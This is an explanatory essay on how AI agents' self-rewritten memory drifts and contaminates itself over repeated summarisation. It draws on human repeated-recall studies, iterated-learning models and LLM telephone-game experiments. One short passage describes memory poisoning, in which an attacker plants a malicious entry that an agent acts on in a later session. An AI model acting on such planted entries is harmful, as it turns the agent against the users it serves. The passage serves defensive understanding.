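# Drift and self-contamination in AI agents that summarise and rewrite their own memory

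## How an agent keeps and rewrites its own memory

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a search engine or a code editor, reads the results and picks the next step. Agents that work on the same codebase for weeks, or act as someone's assistant for months, need a memory, because each time it is called, a language model has only its training and the text that the surrounding software gives it.

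A long-running agent wrote much of that text itself. The raw record is the unedited log of what people said, what the agent did and what its tools returned. Derived memory is anything a model wrote from the raw record or from its own earlier notes, such as a summary or an extracted fact. Agents read their derived memory, act on it and rewrite it, sometimes dozens of times, and a mistake made in one rewrite becomes part of the material for the next.

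### Why an agent has to shorten its history

The context window is all the text that a model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its developer documentation for Claude, compares it to working memory. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's current models have a window of one million tokens, and some older ones have 200,000. Standing instructions, every message, every file the agent has opened, tool descriptions and the model's own reasoning all count towards the limit. If the input alone exceeds the window, the service rejects the request.

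Agents fill a context window much faster than people chatting do, since one tool call can return a whole file. A developer may want to shorten the history long before the window is full, because accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

How often an agent compacts its context depends a lot on the tool. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* analysed 8,058 logged sessions with two families of coding agent, Claude and OpenAI's Codex. It counted a compaction whenever the input shrank by at least 64,000 tokens from near its peak and did not quickly grow back, so it would miss smaller ones. Only 8.8% of sessions had any (4.4% for Claude, 17.4% for Codex), and the problem is mainly in long sessions. Sessions with at least one averaged 3.5, and the top 1% of those on Codex had 37 or more. About four in five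 compactions came while the agent was working, after a tool result, with no new message from the user.

### Rolling summaries and compaction

Compaction means replacing an agent's conversation history with a shorter version when its context window fills up. AWS's *Compaction* describes how this works for Claude models on Amazon's cloud. Once the input passes a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default, the model summarises the conversation so far. The service then drops every message before the summary, and the agent continues from the summary. In AWS's sample figures, the model reads 180,000 tokens and writes 3,500, about 2% of what it read.

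The wording of the request matters because it is the model's only guidance on what to keep. The default prompt, which also appears in Anthropic's *Compaction*, is a request for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", with a warning that the raw history "may not be accessible". It contains nothing about who said what or how sure they were. Developers can replace it with their own prompt.

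A second compaction summarises what is then in the window, which is the first summary plus the newer messages. The result is a rolling summary, which a model updates from the previous version and new events without seeing the full history. After five compactions, a remark from the first hour of work has been summarised five times.

Products soften this in different ways:

- With the newer version of the feature that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends, a developer can keep the last few turns word for word and summarise only what came before.
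- In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software afterwards reloads the project's main instruction file from disk and re-reads up to five recently changed files, as Anthropic explains. An instruction that somebody gave only in conversation has no such backup.
- Inspect, the agent-testing software behind UK AISI's *Compaction* (the institute is the British government's AI safety testing body), can warn the model to save notes elsewhere before the cut.
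- In the chat service that Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* covers, the summary is an added layer that does not replace the original conversation, and successive summaries accumulate.

OpenAI's method is harder to inspect. Its service returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward, and developers may delete what came before it. Nobody outside the company can read the item to see what it left out.

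A developer can also delete old tool results by a fixed rule instead of summarising them, an option in Anthropic's *Context editing*. Deletion also loses detail, but it can't reword anything.

### Scratchpads

A scratchpad is a file or text area where an agent keeps notes during a task, rereading and editing them as needed. Unlike a compaction summary, it contains only what the model chose to write down as it worked, and it is stored outside the conversation, so it remains after the conversation history is removed.

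Claude Code's "auto memory" extends this idea across sessions. Anthropic says each project has a folder of plain text files, with an index and one file per topic. The model saves the user's preferences and corrections there, along with deadlines and decisions that it could not work out from the code. At the start of each conversation the software loads the first 200 lines of the index, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less. The model opens the topic files only when it needs them.

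That size limit forces rewriting. When the index gets close to it, the software reminds the model to shorten the file by merging or dropping stale entries. If the index goes over, the model gets an error and an instruction to rewrite it, and the software won't load anything past the limit next time. The software also stamps each note with the time of the latest write, as a sign of how current the fact is, so an old claim gets a new date even if the model only rewords the note.

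### Persistent stores

A persistent store holds memory outside the context window, and in later sessions the agent reads only the parts that a search returns. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual design, in which the software turns each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetches the entries closest to the current request. The closest entry may not be the useful one. For example, a user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but the log hardly resembles the question.

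Memory entries can be raw records, extracted facts or generalisations. Consolidation merges several records into fewer, more general ones. In Du's example, three separate corrections of a date format become "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY".

The large providers now run consolidation as a background job. In Anthropic's *Dreams*, a "dream" takes an existing memory store and 1 to 100 past session transcripts and produces a new store, merging duplicates and replacing contradicted entries with the latest value. It leaves the old store unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. OpenAI uses the same word for the process that builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex turns earlier threads into memory files on the user's machine.

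An agent may need to rewrite its memory because stored details go out of date. In OpenAI's own example, relayed in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, ChatGPT changes "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026" once the date has passed. But if the update is based only on the date, it could record a trip that the user cancelled. Users can review a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, though OpenAI cautions that the summary may not include every detail or source the system can draw on.

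### The update rule

All this rewriting has one form. Let M be the memory and x the new events, including the agent's own actions and their results:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

U is the rewrite: a model reads the previous memory and the new events, and writes the next version. (Du gives a fuller formula with separate terms for actions, feedback and reward.) Written out for three steps, the rule is

M₃ = U(U(U(M₀, x₁), x₂), x₃)

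so the first event has gone through the model three times and the latest one once. Any error in M₂ is an input to M₃, and the model has nothing else to check the first two events against.

Rebuilding from the full log looks different:

Mₜ = S(x₁, …, xₜ)

Here S summarises the whole log afresh at each step. It can make mistakes too, perhaps more of them, because the log is long and models process long inputs less well. But S does not use M₅ to write M₆, so an error at step 5 disappears at step 6 unless the model happens to make it again.

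An append-only store adds an entry for each new event and never edits the earlier ones. If entry 5 is wrong, it stays wrong, and a search may well return it, but storing entry 6 neither copies the error nor changes entry 4. The drawback is that old and new values accumulate together, and the agent has to find the right one.

As a simplified illustration of the gap, suppose that each pass through the model keeps a detail with probability 0.95, independently of the other passes. Under the update rule, the chance that the detail survives k rewrites is 0.95ᵏ, which is about 60% after 10 rewrites and 15% after 37, the number at the high end of the Codex sessions. If the agent rebuilds its memory from the log instead, the chance is 95% every time. Real passes won't be independent, because a detail that has survived two summaries is probably the kind that models tend to keep, and the calculation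 covers only lost details. Still, a rewriting step that looks very reliable in a single test can do badly over a long task.

Agents use the first rule mostly because it takes less compute. Its input stays about the same size however long the agent has run, whereas S has to re-read a log that has already outgrown the context window. Some systems mix the rules. Anthropic's dreams read old memory and raw transcripts together, so the model can check anything those transcripts cover. For older entries, it has only the memory store to rely on.

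### Drift and self-contamination

Drift is the growing gap between derived memory and the raw records it should represent as an agent repeatedly rewrites that memory. Every summary leaves things out, but an omission alone isn't drift. Du uses "summarization drift" more narrowly, for the loss of rarely mentioned details. In Du's example, an instruction never to call the production database directly remains after one compression but is gone by the third. Here the term also covers details that a model changes or adds.

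Self-contamination happens when an agent's own errors or guesses enter its memory and the agent later reads them as evidence. Drift and self-contamination often occur together, but either can occur alone. A memory that only loses details drifts without contaminating itself, while an agent with a perfect append-only log can still record a wrong guess and later treat it as fact. What an agent writes to memory affects its later actions, and those actions affect what it writes next, which is why Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

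Memory drift also differs from the forgetting that machine-learning researchers see in training, when fitting a model to new data damages what it learned before. That damage is in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that an agent with persistent memory can adapt without any change to its weights. The faulty memory is ordinary stored data, and if it is plain text, somebody can open and correct it.

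Poisoning is also a separate problem from drift, which needs no attacker, although it exploits the same stores. An attacker plants a false or malicious entry in one session, and it takes effect much later, after the attacker has gone. Ding and colleagues list lossy consolidation as a risk of its own. It can delete the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, while the summary still scores well on overall recall.

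### Dana's deadline

Take a project assistant that sits in on a team's meetings. In one of them it hears: "Dana thinks the deadline may move to 14 March." It stores the remark, summarises its notes several times over the following weeks, and then has to plan the final review. By that time the sentence may have gone wrong in any of these ways:

| What went wrong | What the memory now contains |
|---|---|
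| Detail lost | Dana thinks the deadline may move. |
| Content changed | Dana thinks the deadline may move to 4 March. |
| Speaker lost | The deadline may move to 14 March. |
| Doubt lost | According to Dana, the deadline is moving to 14 March. |
| Own inference added | Dana thinks the deadline may move to 14 March because the client needs more time. |

The faults combine to turn drift into self-contamination. Without the speaker and the doubt, the entry is "Deadline: 14 March", which looks just as a summary of a project plan should. The assistant books the review for 12 March and emails a supplier that the deadline is 14 March. Its email goes into the log, so at the next rewrite the model finds two mentions of 14 March instead of one, though nobody has confirmed the date.

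An agent can answer wrongly even when its notes are accurate. In *Conversational Hallucination Drift*, Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya sorted memory failures on 500 questions about long chat histories into commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. Confabulation occurred even when the text given to the model contained the correct answer. Their system used a fairly small model and got only 24.9% of the questions right, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the distinction between errors in storing information and errors in reading it is useful.

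### Why compare it with human memory

People rebuild a memory from fragments and expectations when they recall it, and psychologists have long measured how a story changes when somebody retells it repeatedly. An agent that works from its own last summary is in a similar position, so the human experiments can help predict where its memory will fail.

The main difference is that a computer can keep an exact copy, and some products do. OpenAI says that deleting what ChatGPT remembers does not delete the chats it came from. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* advertises a log that shows which agent and session a memory came from, with the option to roll back to an earlier version. Claude Code, according to Anthropic, deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps its memory files, so a note about Dana's deadline can outlast the only record of what Dana said.

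## What repeated recall does to human memory

Psychologists have been testing repeated recall for more than a century. People's accounts got worse with every retelling in some experiments and better in others. The time between attempts and the accuracy of what people first recalled explain much of the difference.

### Bartlett's two methods

Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, began the most famous of these experiments around the First World War and published them in *Remembering* (1932). His best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a short Native American folk tale. Two young men go to hunt seals, and warriors in a canoe ask them to join a raid. One goes. During the fight his companions say he has been shot, but he feels nothing and decides they are ghosts. He goes home, tells his story, and dies at sunrise as something black comes out of his mouth. Bartlett wanted to see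 what educated English readers would do with a story that made little sense to them.

In repeated reproduction, one person recalls the same material several times. Bartlett's participants read the story twice and wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later, then again at growing intervals, in one case after ten years. *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (Wagoner, 2015) describes the typical changes. Hunting seals became fishing, and over half the participants had turned the canoes into boats by their second version. Place names changed and then disappeared, and only one of the 20 participants kept any. One person decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which removed the supernatural part of the story. People altered whatever puzzled them until it fitted something they already knew, which Bartlett called rationalisation.

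The first retelling, a quarter of an hour after reading, changed the story most and set the outline and order of the later versions. In his chapter *Experiments on Remembering*, Bartlett noted that frequent recall fixes a story's form very quickly, while with long gaps between recalls the changes may continue almost indefinitely.

In serial reproduction, the story passes along a chain of people, each of whom reads the previous person's version and writes it out 15 to 30 minutes later. In one of Bartlett's chains, the "something black" became a black thing that rushed out of the man's mouth, then his soul, then his spirit. By the last version it was gone, and he simply died. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few versions, and some opinions were reversed. Bartlett also noticed that a single omission could lead to a series of connected changes, because the next person had to make sense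 of a story with a part missing.

Someone who recalls a story for the fourth time still has some memory of the original, whereas the fourth person in a chain of retellings has only the third person's text. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared repeated recall by one person with recall along a chain, using lists of related words that prompt false memories. After a list like "bed, rest, awake", for example, many people recall "sleep", which wasn't on it. The number of correct words held steady when one person recalled a list repeatedly, but fell markedly along a chain. The number of false words stayed about the same in both cases, so they made up a growing share of what the chain recalled, which means that a memory can become less trustworthy without gaining new errors.

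### Whether the results hold up

Bartlett published examples, but few counts and no statistics. Because he never pressed his participants to be accurate, Gauld and Stephenson (1967) suspected them of inventing material to fill gaps. They told their own participants to write down only what they were sure of, and found few errors. More conscientious people made fewer still. But as Wagoner points out, they asked for recall straight after the story and did not count omissions or swaps such as boats for canoes. Their result suggests that some of Bartlett's distortions were guesses, but it is weak evidence about what happens over weeks or months.

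Ballard found in 1913 that people recalled more of a poem on later attempts, and researchers in the 1970s found the same with pictures. To explain why these results were the opposite of what Bartlett saw, Wheeler and Roediger (1992), in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, varied both the material and the time between tests. Recall improved from one test to the next when the tests were close together, but people forgot when the gaps were long. The type of material made little difference.

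Bergman and Roediger (1999) repeated Bartlett's procedure most closely, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* Their participants recalled "The War of the Ghosts" after 15 minutes and after a week, and those the researchers could find recalled it again after six months. Participants forgot more of the story over time, and a growing share of what they did recall was distorted. At long delays they also added statements of their own. Some participants received strict instructions and others loose ones. According to Wagoner, the instructions seemed to affect the first test, but the groups did not differ a week later. So guessing under loose instructions can't explain most of what Bartlett found.

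How far this applies to more ordinary material is less clear. Wynn and Logie (1998) had first-year students repeatedly recall events from their first days at university, and found little forgetting and very few errors. Paul (1959) wrote a version of "The War of the Ghosts" with the missing links filled in, which people remembered better than the original, and they remembered a story about secretaries better than either. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that textbooks wrongly present Bartlett as believing that memory is always unreliable. Bartlett gave several examples of very accurate recall, and on his theory material should survive more or less unchanged if it fits what a person already knows. He later wrote that literal recall was possible but needed "special constricting conditions". Distortion is therefore common with strange material and long gaps, but recall does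 not always produce it.

### When an earlier answer replaces the original

Bartlett's experiments don't show whether recalling a story changes the memory of it, or whether the memory fades anyway and each recall only reveals how far it has faded.

Bridge and Paller (2012), in *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion*, tried to measure the effect of recalling something once. Twelve people learned where 180 pictured objects belonged on a screen, practising until they had placed each one within 3.9 cm of the right spot twice in a row. The next day they placed 120 of the objects from memory, with no feedback. On the third day they placed all 180.

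Recalling the locations of those 120 objects on the second day helped people place them more accurately on the third day than the 30 objects that had not appeared on the second. Accuracy for the remaining 30, which people saw but did not place on the second day, fell in between and was not reliably different from either group. But recall also pulled the final answers towards the second day's mistakes. On average, the objects ended up 4.9 cm from the correct location and only 3.6 cm from where the same person had put them the day before. For 69% of the objects, the last answer was closer to the previous answer than to the correct location. The size of the second day's error made no difference to whether this happened, so it wasn't limited to locations that people had largely forgotten.

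Bridge and Paller say they cannot rule out another explanation. A person's memory of a location may have shifted before the second day. Both answers would then come from the same faulty memory, and they would lie close together even if the first had no influence on the second.

Roediger, Jacoby and McDermott (1996), in *Misinformation Effects in Recall*, give stronger evidence on whether producing an error makes people more likely to repeat it, because they varied how likely people were to produce one. Participants saw slides of a crime and then read an account of it that got some details wrong. On a first test, different instructions made people more or less likely to give the wrong details. Two days later, everyone took a second test and was told to answer only if they were sure they had seen the item in the slides. Wrong answers were most common when people had already given the wrong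 detail on the first test. In those cases, people were also more likely to say that they remembered the detail rather than just knew it.

A later experiment by Bridge and Voss had a similar result with locations. People first learned where an object belonged on one background, such as an ocean scene, then tried to put it in the same position on a different background and got it wrong. When the first background returned, they had to choose between the original position, their own wrong answer and a new position, and they chose their own answer. Scientific American reports that they "always" did so, which probably overstates the data, but the direction of the effect fits the other experiments.

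Misinformation doesn't always distort memory. WashU's *Misinformation may improve event recall, study finds* describes experiments in which people who noticed that a detail was wrong did not form a false memory, and sometimes remembered the event better.

### Errors that survive correction

Hearing the original again may not correct the errors that recall has fixed in place. Kay (1955) read participants the original text again after each attempt to recall it, over six sessions, so that they could notice their mistakes. Their later versions still closely resembled their own first versions.

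Fritz, Morris and colleagues (2000), in *When further learning fails*, repeated the experiment and again found that after the first attempt at recall, three more presentations of the text produced very little further learning. They tried to prevent this by warning people not to rely on their earlier attempts, making each presentation more distinctive, and having people count their own errors and omissions, but none of these methods worked. An earlier experiment, *Repeated Presentation and Retention of Meaningful Information* (1972), found considerable repetition of errors even on multiple-choice questions, where people only had to recognise the right answer.

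Outside correction worked better in a long study of memories of 11 September 2001. Hirst and colleagues surveyed people shortly after the attacks and at intervals over ten years, asking about the attacks and how each person had heard the news. People forgot a good deal early on, and then their accounts settled down. Their confidence stayed high throughout. Hirst and colleagues put the rapid forgetting in the first year, while the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* puts it in the first three.

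Errors were more likely to persist when nothing could correct them. Newspapers and television kept repeating the facts of the attacks, and this coverage and the conversations that followed helped people correct their mistakes about those facts. The coverage couldn't correct a person's memory of where they had been when they heard the news. Once someone's account of that had changed, they were more likely to repeat the changed version than to go back to the first one.

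### When recall helps

Practising recall can help people remember material for longer. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students read short passages and then either reread them or write down what they could remember, without feedback. Five minutes later, the students who had reread the passage recalled slightly more of it, 81% against 75%. After a week, the students who had practised recall were ahead, by 56% to 42%. Psychologists call this benefit the testing effect, or retrieval practice.

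Repeatedly recalling something helps people remember it, and this is one of the firmer findings in the psychology of memory. Soderstrom, Kerr and Bjork (2015), in *The Critical Importance of Retrieval—and Spacing—for Learning*, replicated a well-known experiment by Karpicke and Roediger, in which further tests kept helping people remember an item after they could already recall it. In Soderstrom and colleagues' second experiment, restudying also helped when they controlled for the spacing between repetitions.

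The testing effect and Bartlett's distortions are compatible if recall strengthens whatever a person produces, right or wrong. In a typical testing experiment, students recall a text they have just read or items they have practised, so most of what they produce is correct. The researchers also mainly count correct answers. In the experiments on distortion, people had waited a long time or had read something false, so more of what they strengthened was wrong. Bridge and Paller found both effects for the same objects. The final answers were closer to the truth with recall than without it, but also closer to the previous day's mistake.

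Research on word lists fits this account fairly well. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) report that after a single study session, correct recall tends to stay stable over repeated tests while false recall tends to increase, although false recall did not increase in *Bartlett revisited*. Feedback can shift the balance towards correct recall. When Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2008) told people the right answers to general-knowledge questions after a test, it also helped them retain correct answers they had doubted. Those answers were short, separate facts, which may be why feedback worked there and did so little for Kay's passages.

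### Reconsolidation

One proposed explanation for these changes is reconsolidation. The brain takes hours to stabilise a new memory, a process called consolidation. According to this theory, recalling a memory makes it unstable again, and the brain takes a few hours to restabilise it. Interference during that time could weaken or alter the memory.

The idea became prominent through work on rats. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. Later they played the tone again and injected the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, with a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The rats then showed much less fear of the tone. The drug did not have this effect on rats that had not heard the tone again before the injection.

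Schiller and colleagues (2010) looked for something similar in people, without drugs. They taught volunteers to expect a mild shock when they saw a coloured square. A day later they showed some of the volunteers the square as a reminder, waited ten minutes, and then showed it many times with no shock. The next day the fear did not return in that group, but it did in people who had no reminder or who had waited six hours after it.

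Attempts to repeat the human findings have mostly failed. Chalkia and colleagues (2020) ran a preregistered replication of Schiller's experiment and found no lasting reduction in fear. Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016) tried four times, without success, to repeat a different result, in which people remembered a finger-tapping sequence less well if they learned a new one just after recalling it. In three further experiments with sequences like phone numbers, recalling the old sequence seemed to protect it.

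Other human evidence is suggestive but can be interpreted in more than one way. *Parameters of Memory Reconsolidation* describes a brain-scanning study in which people learned two lists of objects on different days. If brain activity from the first session reappeared just before an object on the second list, people were more likely to say later that the object came from the first list. This error concerns where a memory came from, and the original memories may have been intact. Bridge and Paller likewise could not tell whether recall had altered the old memory or created a new one that competed with it.

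Whether reconsolidation changes the original memory in people remains unsettled. The behavioural findings don't depend on this question, because a person who repeats yesterday's wrong answer is wrong whether the original memory has changed or is merely harder to reach. In an agent, it is easy to check whether the software overwrote the original file or added a second one.

### Predictions for agents

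An agent that keeps a rolling summary is like someone in one of Bartlett's chains, because it has not even a faint memory of the original to fall back on. It is also like one person recalling a story repeatedly, and more so, because the same model does every rewrite with the same habits. But unlike any of Bartlett's participants, it has the previous version in front of it and could copy it exactly. The human percentages therefore won't carry over, and models may well invent less, as *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* suggests. It is more reasonable to expect the effects to run in the same direction, which leads to four predictions.

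1. Harm should follow rewriting and not reading. If an agent reads its notes a hundred times without editing them, the notes should be as good as before, and errors should increase with the number of rewrites. The human finding behind this is firm in one respect: what people produce when they recall affects what they recall later. But people can't look something up in their own memory without recalling it, so psychology has no clean test of reading alone. That half of the prediction rests on how files work. It also has an exception, because an agent that reads a note, acts on it and logs the action has written something new, as the assistant did when it emailed the supplier about Dana's deadline.

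2. Early errors should anchor later versions. For one person recalling repeatedly, this rests on firm findings, from Kay's passages to the misinformation experiments. Chains are less clear. Nahari and colleagues (2015), whose work Wagoner reviews, found that the accuracy of the first version affected how a chain developed but not where it ended up. An error in an agent's first summary should therefore persist through the next several rewrites, while over a very long run the model's own habits may matter more than the starting point.

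3. Unusual details should go first. The evidence here is mixed. Bartlett's participants dropped or rationalised what they found strange, but he also saw odd details survive and grow in his experiments with picture signs. When Kashima (2000) passed a story along chains of five people, the details that went against gender stereotypes did well in the early links, as *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* also reports, and the stereotyped details did better towards the end. A safer version is that striking details may last for a few rewrites and then disappear or turn into something more ordinary. Names and numbers are at risk sooner. "Dana" and "14 March" are both of that kind.

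4. Accurate feedback should protect. This is well supported for short facts, and the study of 11 September points the same way for public events. For longer texts the evidence goes against it, since neither Kay nor Fritz and colleagues could get people to correct their first version by showing them the original. An agent might have the same trouble if it receives the raw record together with its own faulty summary and starts from the summary. A developer can also withhold the old summary and give the model only the record, which no psychologist could do with Kay's participants, and the prediction is that this should work better.

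## Why repeated rewriting pulls text towards what the writer expects

In one of Bartlett's chains, as in an agent's rolling summary, each writer works only from the previous version. As a result, details disappear, and whatever remains moves towards what the writer would expect to read. The mathematics behind both effects is fairly simple.

### Lost details stay lost

Let X be the raw record and M₁, M₂ and M₃ successive versions of the memory. If the model writes each version from the one before and sees nothing else, then

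I(X; M₁) ≥ I(X; M₂) ≥ I(X; M₃)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The rule, called the data processing inequality, means that no rewrite can contain more information about the raw record than the version it came from. If M₂ has lost the date of Dana's deadline, no prompt will recover it from M₂. The model may guess a date, perhaps correctly, but the guess is based on what deadlines are usually like, not on anything Dana said.

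The inequality applies only while no other information comes in. If somebody mentions the date again, or the agent opens the log, the memory can improve. The inequality also doesn't determine how fast information disappears, since a model that copies M₂ exactly loses nothing.

To get a speed, go back to the simplified case in which every rewrite has the same chance of keeping a detail. If that chance is s, the detail survives n rewrites with probability

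P(n) = sⁿ

With s = 0.97, half the details are gone after 23 rewrites, and about 40% are left after 30.

Real details don't all have the same chance, s, of surviving a rewrite. Suppose half are sturdy, with s = 0.999, and half are fragile, with s = 0.8. The share that survives drops to 55% after ten rewrites but only to 49% after thirty, because by then almost all the fragile details have gone. So a memory that loses a lot early and then seems stable may have already lost its fragile details.

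### Why the rest converges

Loss doesn't explain why Bartlett's participants turned canoes into boats and not into something else. Iterated learning, a model from research on language change, explains it better. In this model, each learner picks up a language from sentences the previous learner produced. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out where such a chain ends if the learners follow Bayes' rule.

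A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, p(h), which is the probability it gives each hypothesis h before seeing any data. When data d arrive, it combines the prior with the evidence to get a posterior:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h)

The learner then draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and uses it to produce new data for the next learner.

If the current hypotheses in many parallel chains follow the prior, the pairs of hypotheses and data follow the joint distribution p(d | h) p(h). Drawing a new hypothesis from p(h | d) doesn't change that joint distribution, so the new hypotheses also follow the prior. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain doesn't run in a fixed cycle, then by a standard theorem the chains reach the prior from any starting point, and in the long run the original data have no influence on the result.

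A case with two possible states makes this less abstract. Say that a rewrite changes "canoe" to "boat" 10% of the time and "boat" to "canoe" 2% of the time. In the long run, the share of versions with "boat" is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02) ≈ 83%

whichever word the first version used. Each rewrite looks faithful, since it keeps the word at least nine times in ten, but the small difference between the two error rates decides the outcome.

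Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, applied the theory to Bartlett's procedure, replacing his stories with a single number, the width of a drawn fish. Because people see and remember widths imprecisely, their best estimate is a compromise between the fish they saw and the fish they expect:

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − λ)μ₀ + λxₙ + εₙ₊₁

Here xₙ is the nth version, μ₀ is the mean of the prior, and ε is random noise that averages zero. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the person relies on the version in front of them. On average the noise cancels out, so the distance from the prior mean shrinks by a factor of λ at each step:

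E[xₙ] − μ₀ = λⁿ(x₀ − μ₀)

With λ = 0.9, about 35% of the original distance is left after 10 rewrites and 12% after 20. If a raw record lists a job as taking 30 days and the writer expects such jobs to take 10, the average figure will be about 17 days after 10 rewrites and about 12 after 20.

The size of λ depends on the noise in what the person perceives, σₓ², relative to the spread of the prior, σ₀²:

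λ = 1 / (1 + σₓ²/σ₀²)

The pull is stronger when perception is noisier or expectations are firmer. In a single step, leaning towards what is usual makes an estimate from poor evidence more accurate on average. But the next person treats that estimate as a fresh observation and leans towards the same expectation again, so each step adds weight to the expectation without adding new evidence.

Xu and Griffiths tested this on students. They trained one group on fish that averaged 3.66 cm wide and another on fish that averaged 4.72 cm, then ran a chain of 18 people in each group from the same set of starting widths. The first person's answers averaged about 4.2 cm in both groups, but the eighteenth person's averaged 3.20 cm in the group trained on narrower fish and 3.68 cm in the other. In a second experiment, each person repeatedly reproduced their own earlier answers without knowing it. Over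 the last 20 of 40 rounds, the groups averaged 3.32 cm and 4.01 cm. The groups moved apart in the predicted direction in both experiments, although both ended below their training averages. Xu and Griffiths suspected that people already expected narrower fish, and another experiment without training supported this.

The second experiment is closer to an agent's situation. Its result slightly overstates how consistently chains converge, because Xu and Griffiths excluded anyone whose chains did not. But they excluded only six of the 46 participants across all their criteria.

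### Where language models break the assumptions

The proof requires every learner to have the same prior, to see only the previous learner's output, and to choose a hypothesis by sampling. It also requires the chain to have no "sinks", states that it can enter but never leave. An agent that always uses the same model and prompt meets the first requirement reasonably well, but it is less clear that it meets the others.

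If a model always copies a certain note word for word, that note is a sink. A chain with several sinks can end in any of them, depending partly on where it starts. In the Gaussian case, exact copying means λ is 1 and there is no noise, so the number stays the same.

Models don't always sample either. Developers can lower a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, until it nearly always picks the most likely continuation. Griffiths and Kalish found that when learners choose the most probable hypothesis, the outcome depends on how much information passes between them as well as on the prior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to tell whether a model is sampling or choosing the most probable option.

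An agent also receives new events at each rewrite. If these events mention a fact again, they can pull the memory of it back towards the truth. The theory therefore applies best to facts that came up only once, early on.

A language model may not have a prior in the required sense. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses these chains to measure models' priors, but warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. For an agent, I(X; M) still can't rise in a closed chain, but "prior" is better used loosely to mean what the model tends to write under a particular instruction.

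Repeated rewriting may pull text towards what the writer expects even if the writer is not a Bayesian learner. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ferdinand and colleagues found similar dynamics in non-Bayesian learners, because imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction was enough to produce them. I therefore expect the pull to appear in models more reliably than the exact endpoint the theory predicts.

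### Telephone games with language models

Researchers have tested this by having a model rewrite a text, giving the result to a fresh copy of the model, and repeating. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, all now old. They started from 20 texts written by people, ran five chains per text, and tried three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At every step they measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

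To measure the pull, they fitted a line that predicts each property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final = I + s × initial

In this equation, I is the intercept and s is the slope, not the survival probability above. The point of convergence, or attractor, is I / (1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. If s is 0, the starting text has no effect on the end result. The slope covers all 50 steps, so it corresponds to λ⁵⁰ in the Gaussian model. A slope of 0.5, where half the original difference disappears, corresponds to a λ of about 0.986. Each rewrite then removes about 1.4% of the remaining difference, which would be hard to notice in a single rewrite.

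Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and quickly fell to almost zero. Single-step tests could be misleading. After one step of the "take inspiration" task, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but by the ninth step they were more toxic.

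All four measures concern style, however, and a text could keep the same length and tone while every fact in it changed. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured factual accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B translated short English documents into another language and back 100 times. A separate model split each version into individual claims and checked them against the original, a method called FActScore.

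In one chain through Thai, the original story was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined instead. By the hundredth, the figure of 50,000 was still there, but it was now the compensation, in dollars, that a small car received because a rock had hit it.

The damage depended heavily on the language. On news articles, Llama lost accuracy more than four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. When one chain combined four intermediate languages and two models, the factual score fell to 0.054 out of 1 by the tenth round. Translation is a harsher test than most memory systems face, but Mohamed and colleagues found that models also steadily lost facts when they only rephrased English text.

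Setting the temperature close to zero helped. Accuracy fell during the first two rounds and then held steady, perhaps because the chain had reached a text that the model kept reproducing. A stricter prompt, with instructions not to add, omit or modify details, also preserved more of the original. The low-temperature result makes Mohamed and colleagues' claim that distortion is unavoidable seem too strong.

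### The instruction is part of the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of experiments that use language models to simulate human societies, argues that many of their results come from the instructions rather than the models' own tendencies. The experiments it reruns include a telephone game by Liu and colleagues (2025), in which the original prompt told 15 agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible".

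The audit compared that prompt with one that left out the request for accuracy and one that asked agents to be as inaccurate as possible. Without the request for accuracy, similarity to the original message fell significantly faster. The difference between leaving out the request and asking for inaccuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), but this is only weak evidence that the two are equivalent, since a larger experiment might well find a difference.

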